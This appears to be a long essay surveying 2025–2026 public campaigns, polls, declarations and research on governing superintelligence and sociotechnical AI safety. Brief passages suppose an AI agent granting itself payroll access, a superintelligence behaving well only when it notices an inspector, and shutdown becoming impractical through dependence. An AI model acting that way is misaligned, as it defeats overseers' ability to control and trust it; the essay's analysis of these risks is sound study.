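The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, went further than the letters of 2023. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The institute wrote and circulated the statement, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*.

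Bengio, Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed the call for a prohibition, as they had signed earlier appeals. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists more surprising names, including Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Also on the list are a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI, a former president of Ireland, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

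The Center for AI Safety initially counted over 50,000 signatures on the statement. The statement's website later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters shows 134,015, probably the latest figure, since the list also includes a text from March 2026.

The second condition is more unusual, because safety researchers had mostly asked whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Under this statement, even a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would stay forbidden until the public wanted it, so the decision to build it would be political as well as technical. But the statement doesn't specify which public has to agree or how to measure its agreement.

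Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI, objected that the statement didn't explain how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Some details came later. By September 2026 Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, was asking every country to license AI systems before companies develop them, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt work on AI that improves itself (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). Russell called the 2025 proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", which is hard to reconcile with its first line, which asks for a prohibition.

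In a paragraph of context above the statement, the organisers mention economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control, as well as extinction. But the demand itself covers only safety and consent, so a safe and popular superintelligence that put everyone out of work would meet both conditions.

Several signatories suggested building controllable AI tools for science and medicine instead of superintelligence, an option that most scenarios leave out. The actor Stephen Fry, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and the historian Yuval Noah Harari all said that people can get what they want from AI this way.

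### What the 64 percent wanted

The institute published a poll alongside the statement. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, reports the answers of 2,000 American adults surveyed online between 29 September and 5 October. In the most widely quoted result, 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI until it is safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits this figure into 30 percent who said nobody should ever develop it and 34 percent who would allow it once it is confirmed that people can control it and make it safe.

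The other well-known figure is 5 percent, the share who wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used this to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but his 95 percent includes everyone who gave another answer. 16 percent were content for companies to go ahead as quickly as possible or through normal business processes, so about 11 percent must have chosen the latter. Another 16 percent took a position in between. The press release describes the 5 percent as the supporters of the status quo, although "normal business processes" is also a fair description of the status quo.

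The wording could also have steered people. Participants first read a description saying that superhuman AI could "outmaneuver human organizations" and that many researchers thought it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". Participants also rated six reasons to develop superhuman AI, including an end to disease and death, and six reasons not to, including human extinction. If the questions came in the order the firm presents the results, participants rated extinction as a risk before they said whether anyone should build superhuman AI, with questions about timelines and regulation in between.

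The lists were balanced in one sense, since the benefits were as extravagant as the risks. But most participants probably had no settled opinion beforehand, and the survey gave them most of what they needed to form one. Some also seem to have found it confusing. 23 percent called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason not to develop the technology, though they more likely misread the scale than meant it.

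Later polls used other questions. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an independent September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. NORC recruits its panel at random, whereas the AI Policy Institute used people who had volunteered to take surveys.

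| Question | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How should superhuman AI be developed? | Bryson Gillette | 64% never, or only once confirmed safe |
| Should companies wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it? | AI Policy Institute | 82% agree |
| A ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe, or no regulation? | AI Policy Institute | 63% ban |
| The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | AI Policy Institute | 21% ban |
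| Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Labow | 64% too fast |

The 82 percent and the 21 percent come from the same voters. Their answers can be consistent, because someone can want companies to prove they have control and expect mandatory standards to make them do it. The ban in the question also covered any system more powerful than today's, a much lower threshold than superintelligence. Still, most of these voters chose a ban only when the alternative was no regulation at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

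The independent poll therefore confirms that Americans are uneasy, but not that they support the statement. The matching 64 percent figures are a coincidence, since thinking that AI is moving too fast is a much weaker view than wanting to prohibit superintelligence.

The choice of topics also mattered. Bryson Gillette asked about mass unemployment as a risk of expert-level AI but not of superhuman AI. In Labow's results, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI, and about as many wanted it to protect workers.

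### A declaration with more demands

In March 2026, unions, churches and family groups backed a text closer to their own concerns, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It contains 33 principles, and 908 people and 313 organisations have signed it. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, says that its backers wrote it over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, endorsed it.

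One principle repeats the two conditions of the 2025 statement almost word for word. Most of the others concern things that the statement didn't ask for:

- **Power.** The declaration opposes AI monopolies and government bailouts, wants people to share the gains broadly, and says that decisions about how AI transforms work and society need democratic support.
- **Family and childhood.** AI should not take the place of family, friends or faith communities. Companies should test chatbots as drug makers test drugs, including for whether they make users more suicidal, and should not profit from a child's attachment to one.
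- **Legal status.** No AI should be a legal person, and nobody should design one that deserves to be.
- **Liability.** Executives should face criminal penalties if their systems cause catastrophic harm.

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, went further still. In a supplement to the declaration, its Tech Institute calls work "an essential element of human dignity" and rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. It asks for stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection, and a role for workers in AI research and development.

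Treating work as part of a person's dignity changes which futures count as good. In the *AI 2027* team's hopeful sequel, hardly any Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s. On this view, that future involves a serious loss even if payments to people without work are well funded, and progress on alignment would not fix it.

The declaration also opposes transhumanism. Its preamble attacks "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant the person and the family. Gebru and Torres had made a similar accusation from the left. The declaration's principle against building AI that deserves personhood would rule out Bostrom's future of happy digital minds even if everyone agreed that such a future was safe.

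The declaration does more than add names to an existing demand, but it doesn't rank its principles, which makes it easier for Bannon and Rice to sign the same document. People who agree on shared prosperity may still disagree about a tax to pay for it. Only a few sentences describe the preferred future, in which controllable tools bring health and prosperity while people stay in charge. They come closer than any of the 2025 scenarios to describing a good life without superintelligence, but nobody has yet worked out how such a world would maintain its prohibition.

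### The Pope

Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, on 25 May 2026 and devoted it to AI. Piro (2026), in *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'*, explains that it marks the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, the encyclical in which Leo XIII responded to the treatment of workers in the industrial revolution. In the new letter, Leo XIV discusses the dignity of work, truth, social justice and peace, and warns against letting AI concentrate power.

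Leo XIV (2026), in *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, says technology is never neutral, because it acquires the traits of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it, though he doesn't regard it as evil. He also describes the debate as narrow, much as its critics do. In a passage quoted in Opus Dei's *“Magnifica Humanitas,” Pope Leo XIV’s first encyclical* (2026), he writes that some people compete over the future of technology and others reflect on it, while most are "watching and waiting, observing from afar and merely hoping for the best".

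On 30 October the Pope spoke to AI scientists at a meeting of the Pontifical Academy for Life. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure the responsibility of the humans behind them, and said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight (Catholic Culture, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*). He thought people already knew many of the right ethical principles. The "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that would put them into practice (Associated Press, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional*, 2026).

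Pope Leo XIV speaks to about 1.4 billion Catholics, most of whom have never heard of Bostrom. He starts from what work and power do to people rather than from a runaway machine. He also identifies a real gap in international institutions. Aguirre reports that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared in September 2026 that people must keep control of AI. Most of the United Nations' 193 members did not join them, and that same week President Trump told the UN that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

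### Washington renames AI

Trump did adopt the critics' word, though. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", without changing the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The official term therefore also covers simple AI, such as a program that sorts an agency's mail.

The change makes it harder to call for prohibiting superintelligence while keeping ordinary AI, which is what supporters of a prohibition usually want. The 2025 statement depends on that distinction. When both are called superintelligence, a call to prohibit it sounds like a call to prohibit everything from medical scanners to chatbots. This effect may be unintended, and reporters and scientists can still use the older meaning.

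On the same day, Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These are sensible precautions for companies that are going to build powerful AI, but they do not address whether the companies should build superintelligence, and no union or church is a party to them.

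Trump defends this approach mainly by pointing to competition with China, but Americans put less weight on that argument than their government does. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), only 43 percent of adults said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. The share was 54 percent among Republicans, 34 percent among Democrats and 26 percent among people under 30.

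### Jobs, electricity bills and chatbots

Voters could raise their own concerns in the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates from both parties campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres.

People did not need a theory of superintelligence to worry about AI taking jobs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, who pictures self-driving trucks running up and down the I-35 motorway day and night. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic.

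The dispute over data centres is the clearest case of newcomers raising an issue that specialists had passed over. MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay on the intelligence explosion, for example, left out the damage from running data centres, which people living near one were likely to raise. Here too, people wanted rules more than prohibition. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57 percent would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no rules for its AI, but only 38 percent would if the alternative came with safety standards and help for workers.

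According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI didn't seem to sway votes in the election outside some local races and ballot measures, although campaign groups that favour safety rules did well and the industry's groups did poorly. Labow reports that 23 percent of voters trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither to do a good job.

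### A warning from the Chinese Communist Party

In the same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

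The essay came from a new speaker but described the same danger as Good did in 1965, so it illustrates a wider coalition behind an existing frame. American politicians have often argued that slowing down is pointless because China wouldn't do the same. That is harder to assume when an official Chinese journal publishes the same fears. But the essay doesn't commit Beijing to any policy, and Beijing also has a diplomatic interest in looking like the responsible power while Washington rejects international rules. What the party allows Chinese companies to build will be better evidence of what it believes.

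### Who assembled the coalition

A good deal of evidence supports the sceptical view that the old community had simply found more famous people to repeat its message. The Future of Life Institute wrote the 2025 statement and published the accompanying poll. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that Tegmark helped coordinate the 2026 declaration. The institute was also spending up to $8 million on an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, which began in five American states. In its article on the statement, Transformer disclosed that the institute gives money to Transformer's publisher.

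The Future of Life Institute has continued to organise such appeals. In November 2026 it published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* reports praise for the Church from Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder.

The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement of 2023, runs a campaign called Team Human that closely fits the sceptic's description. Its petition, *#TeamHuman*, is fronted by YouTube stars and other online creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them. The campaign's website mentions scams, deepfakes and artists who compete with copies of themselves. But the text that people sign says only that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it, and calls for a global slowdown through international agreements.

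Many signatories gave reasons that the organisers hadn't written for them. In Hardin's press release for the 2025 statement, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads", while Mary Robinson, the former Irish president, talked about human rights and inequality. Hollywood's writers had already gone on strike partly over AI in 2023, and the Vatican had been promoting a code of AI ethics since 2020. One federation of unions added its own list of demands to a declaration.

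Both accounts are partly right. People already worried about children, wages and human dignity, and the institute connected those worries with superintelligence. Without the institute, the teachers' union would probably still have campaigned against harmful chatbots, but it would have been much less likely to endorse a prohibition on a machine that doesn't exist. The established organisations therefore kept much of their power to choose which question was debated, and their new allies contributed more answers to it. Those organisations had much less influence on the encyclical and the arguments over electricity bills.

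### Who is still scarcely heard

Nearly all of this took place in rich countries. Hardin's release names 25 signatories of the 2025 statement, and none comes from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The institute chose those names to interest American reporters, so the full list may be more varied. But all the polls were of Americans, and the declaration's organisers described their movement as one of "ordinary Americans".

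Governments of poorer countries have had little part in making the rules either. A UN advisory body reported in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, had joined none of seven non-UN international agreements and initiatives on AI. Seven countries had joined all of them. When the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, the briefings that Aguirre mentions came from Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who all run AI companies headquartered in the United States.

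The encyclical may be the best exception. Leo XIV spent many years as a missionary and bishop in Peru, and the Vatican published his letter in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, among other languages. But the pope is writing for people in poorer countries, who might raise different subjects if they spoke for themselves. A government in a country with no AI company can't vote on what happens in California. It may care less about who controls a superintelligence there than about whether foreign firms will still need its country's factories and call centres.

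## 2021 to 2026: proposals to study AI in its social setting

Before unions and churches sought a say in whether anyone builds superintelligence, some researchers had already called for a sociotechnical approach to AI safety. This approach studies an AI system and the organisations, laws and people around it as one system. If they are right, an AI could pass every laboratory test and still cause a disaster because of how people use it.

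### What a formal model leaves out

Safety researchers often model alignment as a problem between two parties, a person with goals and an AI with an objective. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) point out in *AI Development for the Public Interest* that much of the formal work borrows from economics and assumes perfectly rational agents. Such models usually leave out managers with deadlines, rival companies, and bystanders who never agreed to be involved.

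Andrus and colleagues describe five "abstraction traps", which they take from earlier work on fairness by Andrew Selbst and others:

- **Framing:** the model leaves out part of the system that matters, such as the judge who reads a computer's risk score.
- **Portability:** engineers reuse a method where it doesn't fit, for instance by treating decisions about bail like decisions about loans.
- **Formalism:** the mathematics misses what people mean by a word. People often judge fairness by the procedure, which a formula about outcomes ignores.
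- **Ripple effects:** the technology changes the people and institutions around it, as when people learn to game a scoring system.
- **Solutionism:** designers assume that a social or political problem has a technical solution.

Andrus and colleagues suggest checking for the traps in reverse order, so researchers would first ask whether a technical solution is worth designing. That is close to asking whether anyone should build superintelligence, a question that can't be posed in the two-party model. Andrus and colleagues acknowledge that safety researchers have studied some wider effects, such as arms races between developers. But they give few cases from AI safety, so their evidence is stronger on what formal models omit than on how often the omissions have done harm.

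A mathematical result from AI safety itself makes the point more precise. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied an optimiser that pursues only some of the things a person cares about. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) explain in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* that, under mild assumptions, the optimiser eventually leaves the person arbitrarily badly off, because it sacrifices the things it doesn't count to get more of the things it does count.

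A simple example shows how. Suppose a company divides 10 units of effort between speed (s) and care (c), and its true success is

U = ln s + ln c, where s + c = 10

The logarithms mean that the company gains less from each extra unit of either, and can't do without one of them entirely. An AI that measures only ln s will keep moving effort from care to speed:

| Speed | Care | What the AI measures | True success |
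|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.609 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.197 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.302 | −2.30 |
| 9.9999 | 0.0001 | 2.303 | −6.91 |

The measured score rises at every step, so a manager who sees only that score will think things are going well. The final step raises the score by about a thousandth of a point but lowers the company's true success by 4.6 points.

Hadfield-Menell offered a second interpretation of this result at a Stanford workshop in November 2023, which brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability. If speed and care are what two different people want, the AI makes the person it leaves out worse off, rather than just failing to help them. This is a good argument for consulting more people, because it starts from premises that many safety researchers already accept. Others at the workshop replied that the argument assumes the features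 are independent. If careless work also slowed the company down because staff had to fix mistakes, the AI would have a reason to protect care.

### Lazar and Nelson, and the three layers

In 2023 Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office, published "AI safety on whose terms?" in *Science*. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), Lazar and Nelson argue that the prevailing technical agenda can't settle what AI companies should be accountable for or how to govern a technology that may transform society. Other people may still worry about an AI that follows its owner's instructions perfectly, because it is aligned with its owner and not necessarily with them.

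Official advisers took a similar view. Data & Society reports that America's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee wanted the country's AI Safety Institute to study broader societal concerns as well as how models are engineered. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* builds on Lazar and Nelson and finds that the rival research communities want many of the same outcomes.

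*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, turned the approach into a plan for testing AI systems at three layers. Capability tests examine the AI and its parts, human interaction tests examine what happens when people use it, and systemic impact tests examine its effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. The tests can run at the same time, and some cover two layers.

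Weidinger and colleagues also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. Most tested capability, and few tested human interaction or systemic impact. Three quarters covered only text, four evaluations covered audio, and none covered video. Even popular subjects had large gaps. Of the 83 evaluations of how AI represents groups of people, 17 percent dealt with gender and occupation, while many other traits, such as age, religion and social class, got little attention.

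Other researchers have since used the three layers in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), on how people disagree when they label text, and in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), on AI agents at work. But testing has been slow to change. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) found that most safety evaluations still judged single responses to prompts that researchers had written. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026), a review of AI agents meant to do social good, counted 36 conceptual studies, 30 simulations, 12 benchmarks, 11 studies with users and only five field studies.

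### An agent that runs a company's software

Suppose a company lets an AI agent run its software. The agent fixes faults, installs updates and decides who can access which files. The three layers would lead to different tests:

| Layer | What testers would do | A failure they might find | Who is best placed to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Run the agent in a sealed copy of the company's systems, with broken code, hidden malicious instructions and chances to exceed its permissions | The agent gives itself access to the payroll | The AI developer |
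| Human interaction | Plant faults in the agent's updates and see whether engineers catch them, in the first week and again after six months | Engineers approve everything and have forgotten how the system works | The company that turns the AI into a product |
| Systemic impact | Find out how many companies rely on the same agent and what they would do if it failed | All of them fail on the same day and nobody can help | Governments and other outsiders |

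The middle row also includes relations between people. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* mentions that managers may judge workers by targets an AI has set. For example, an engineer whose target is to approve 50 updates a day has a good reason to skip reading them.

Suppose the agent passes the first two sets of tests, and that 1,000 companies use it. Each has a 1 percent chance per year of a failure that stops its business. If the failures are independent, about ten companies fail in an average year, at different times, and each can hire outside engineers to get it running again. If every failure comes from a fault in an update that all the companies share, nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year all 1,000 fail together. The average is still ten a year and each company's risk is still 1 percent, but if outside engineers can rescue only 20 companies at a time,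 980 have to wait.

Testing within a single company would not distinguish these two cases. Each company may also have dismissed its own engineers because it reasonably assumed it could hire others in an emergency, so far fewer than 20 rescues may be possible.

The same problem affects the off switch. A capability test can show that the switch works, and a human interaction test can show that staff know how to use it. But if hospitals, banks and power companies all depend on the agent, a government that finds the agent dangerous may be unable to order a shutdown without stopping medical care and payments. This matters for superintelligence because many control plans assume that somebody could turn it off in time.

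Systemic tests also need information that companies don't disclose. At the Stanford workshop, Rishi Bommasani presented an index that rated AI developers on 100 indicators of transparency. According to Valenzuela and Harding, no developer disclosed how its flagship model affected its users and the places where they used it.

### Why so few researchers study people

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers about this and interviewed 17 of them. They recruited mostly through a 2026 conference meant to bring the two fields together. Of those surveyed, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative work such as philosophy.

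All of these groups said they would value doing more research with human participants. Technical researchers collaborated least with other disciplines and saw less advantage in human research than sociotechnical researchers did. Respondents rated ways of studying four risks, including human extinction and the loss of skills. In the statistical model, sociotechnical researchers rated human methods 0.74 points more useful than other methods. This preference was 0.33 points smaller for future risks and 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers. If the 0.74 describes a serious present risk, as the write-up suggests, technical researchers had almost no preference for human methods (0.09 points) when the risk was serious but distant, as superintelligence is.

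The biggest obstacles were practical. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time at 2.6, of funding at 2.3 and of participants at 1.8. One interviewee had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people work with AI after losing a grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Some supervisors also discouraged such work. One doctoral student with a technical adviser planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

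Some doubts about human research were methodological. Interviewees complained of badly controlled experiments and of studies that couldn't answer their research questions. Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", by which they mean adding a few participants to make a study look rigorous. Requiring human subjects in every safety paper would probably lead to a lot of human-washing.

The sample can't show what the field as a whole thinks. About 91 percent of respondents worked in North America or Europe, few worked in industry, and people who attend a conference on bringing safety and ethics together probably already like the idea. The paper's authors, who have all done research with human participants, suspect that a more representative sample would show a larger divide. This is plausible, since the researchers least interested in human studies had little reason to reply.

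### Lessons from disasters

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) review research on well-known disasters involving older technologies to see what AI developers could learn from them. (AUC is a common measure of how accurately a model classifies things.) They didn't run an experiment or draw a sample.

Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that cold could make its rubber seals fail, but the organisation never put that knowledge together and acted on it. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 injured and killed hospital patients, while operators and regulators who trusted its design discounted reports of the harm. When Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX, it argued to regulators that the subsystem had worked well in a military tanker. But the MAX version differed in important ways, and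 pilots didn't know about the differences until after fatal crashes. Boeing fell into the portability trap by relying on good evidence about a different aircraft.

Their AI example is similar to that of the company that measured speed and neglected care. An American healthcare system used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spend less on care than white patients with the same conditions, so the system underestimated Black patients' needs. Its developers had worried about bias but didn't see that using costs as the measure was causing it.

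Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety staff with real authority, records that show who decided what, honest reviews after near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons" who keep looking for faults. These measures are sensible and fairly cheap. But studying disasters alone can't show how much each bad habit adds to the risk, because plenty of companies rush their work and ignore complaints without having a disaster. A better test would compare organisations that had disasters with others that had the same habits but no disaster.

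### Joining safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller, whose co-authorship data suggested that safety and ethics researchers mostly work apart, make three proposals for bringing them together. First, shared benchmarks would require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups fairly. Second, joint conference tracks and doctoral programmes would require technical and social scientists to write papers together, and mixed panels would review them. Third, researchers would combine the two fields' methods. For example, tools for looking inside a model could help auditors find the source of a bias, and methods for consulting affected people could help safety researchers decide which human values an AI should follow.

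The combined methods are the most promising, because each field would get something it lacks. A shared benchmark would be easier to set up, but both halves would test capability, so the two fields could unite around the kind of test that sociotechnical researchers consider insufficient. Such a benchmark also wouldn't have detected the failure of the 1,000 companies.

Joint venues already exist, with mixed results. One person Bo and colleagues interviewed said that attempts to connect the fields at the 2026 conference "didn't quite work this year", and another said that the safety groups had the money and the presence. Bo and colleagues want funders to budget for the higher cost of human research and universities to let students have supervisors from two disciplines. Andrus and colleagues would go further and train AI researchers in clinics like those at medical and law schools, where students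 would work over a long period with the people a system affects.

### Objections and replies

Engineers complain that social critics rarely tell them what to change. Roytburg and Miller call this the "scoping argument": a demand for justice may be right, but engineers can't tell from it what to do to a model's training data. The complaint is fair about some of this work, but researchers have also turned social analysis into usable methods. At the Stanford workshop, Tegan Maharaj described simulations that AI researchers and epidemiologists had built together to model how people mix during an epidemic and compare ways of tracing contacts. The right response to some findings is a rule rather than a change to the model. If too many hospitals depend on one agent, for example, a regulator could require them to keep a backup from another supplier.

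A more serious objection is that studying past systems may not prepare anyone for superintelligence. Shalaleh Rismani recommended a method from safety engineering in which analysts list the losses they want to avoid and work out how people and machines could cause them. But Valenzuela and Harding note that the method assumes analysts know which losses matter and have some control over the system. With a superintelligence, both assumptions could fail. Weidinger and colleagues concede that no evaluation can test for a failure that nobody has anticipated.

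Kroll and colleagues reply that AI is less novel than people think and that organisations fail in familiar ways. This is persuasive about the companies that build AI, which have deadlines and investors like any other company, but less so about the AI itself. A superintelligence might behave well during an inspection because it has noticed the inspector, which a rubber seal can't do. Kroll and colleagues have one example of deliberate concealment, the 2008 financial crisis, in which bankers had the motive and the means to hide risk. Regulators did badly against people no cleverer than themselves, so the example offers little reassurance about superintelligence. It suggests that sociotechnical research should add to technical work on deception rather than replace it.

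Social research may also come too late. Weidinger and colleagues cite Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology is easier to change before people know its effects than after. They recommend testing at every stage, and note that developers can update software after release. This approach works for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it fails if the first serious mistake is irreversible, as people who fear superintelligence expect. Studies with human participants are also slow, and a new model may replace the one under study before the results are in.

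However, organisations and laws change more slowly than models. The next model probably won't much change whether tired engineers check an AI's work or whether a minister has the power to shut down a data centre. Researchers can study such questions years before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### Has it changed any conclusions?

Developers of "explainable" AI assumed that people would make better decisions if a system explained its reasoning. Bo and colleagues cite social research that contradicts this assumption, including experiments which found that explanations can make people rely on the system too much and decide worse. This matters for superintelligence too, since some plans for controlling one depend on people checking explanations from an AI.

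But Bo and colleagues, Kroll and colleagues, and Weidinger and colleagues do not report any study that changed a conclusion about superintelligence itself, such as how likely it is, whether people could control it or whether anyone should build it. So far, social arguments have had more effect than empirical social research. The scenarios in which people gradually lose control, or in which public resistance sends countries down different paths, come from reasoning about institutions, without new data on how people behave.

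Researchers could collect some of that data now. They could ask hospitals and banks to switch off their AI agents for a day, without warning, and record how much of their work they can still do.

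## 2023 to 2026: attempts to bring in the public

Polls and petitions record people's views on questions somebody else wrote, usually before they have had much reason to think about them. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) notes that polls give only a broad idea of how people might judge particular proposals. Since 2023, companies, local governments and campaigners have tried giving ordinary people time and information before asking for their views, as Cremer and Kemp had proposed. AI companies were among the first to try this.

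### What the companies tried

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote in a post about governing superintelligence that people around the world should democratically decide the limits on AI systems. Three days later, the company launched Democratic Inputs to AI, which offered teams grants of $100,000 to test ways of doing this. But the questions OpenAI suggested were about chatbots, such as how they should present disputed views.

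OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. One team asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to users such as a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants explained the values behind their answers and judged which values were wiser. OpenAI then set up a small team to build on the prototypes, and in 2025 it asked about 1,000 people for their views on the written rules for its models and changed some of the rules. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who advised the original programme, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an August 2026 essay, that the programme never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could do. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026.

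Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and improve its own answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans help write one in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants voted on each other's short proposals on a website called Polis and could add their own. The researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant proposals, turned those with broad support into principles, and trained a model on them. About half of the ideas matched Anthropic's own constitution, but the public's version put more weight on impartiality and on meeting the needs of people with disabilities.

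The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well at language and mathematics. Landemore concludes that public input can make a model better. That may be right, but the experiment compared two lists of principles and didn't test whether it mattered who wrote them. If the public's list worked because it stressed impartiality, a member of staff could have written one that worked as well.

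In 2024 Anthropic added a principle about disability rights to the constitution it actually used, and credited the experiment. It used the rest of the public's list only in the experiment. Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts. Anthropic has also used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries what they hope to use AI for. The interviews took a week, but the users had no say in what Anthropic did with their answers.

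Meta held the largest discussions. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. More than 1,000 people took part in each of two later forums on generative AI, where they discussed questions including how transparent chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep people's data.

In all of these exercises, the company chose the subject and could ignore the answer, and no company asked the public whether it should build its next model. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* says that people saw many of the early experiments as "nice to have", which made them easy to keep away from important decisions.

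### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly gives its members more time than these exercises did, and usually advises a public authority. Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held one on AI in May and June 2026.

Someone first has to set the question for a public assembly. In Snohomish County, the question was how the county should use AI to make its services more effective and efficient, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*. It was not about superintelligence. Local journalists had obtained thousands of pages of chat logs showing how officials in the city of Everett used ChatGPT. Their reporting prompted the assembly, according to Cascade PBS (2026), which published some of the stories.

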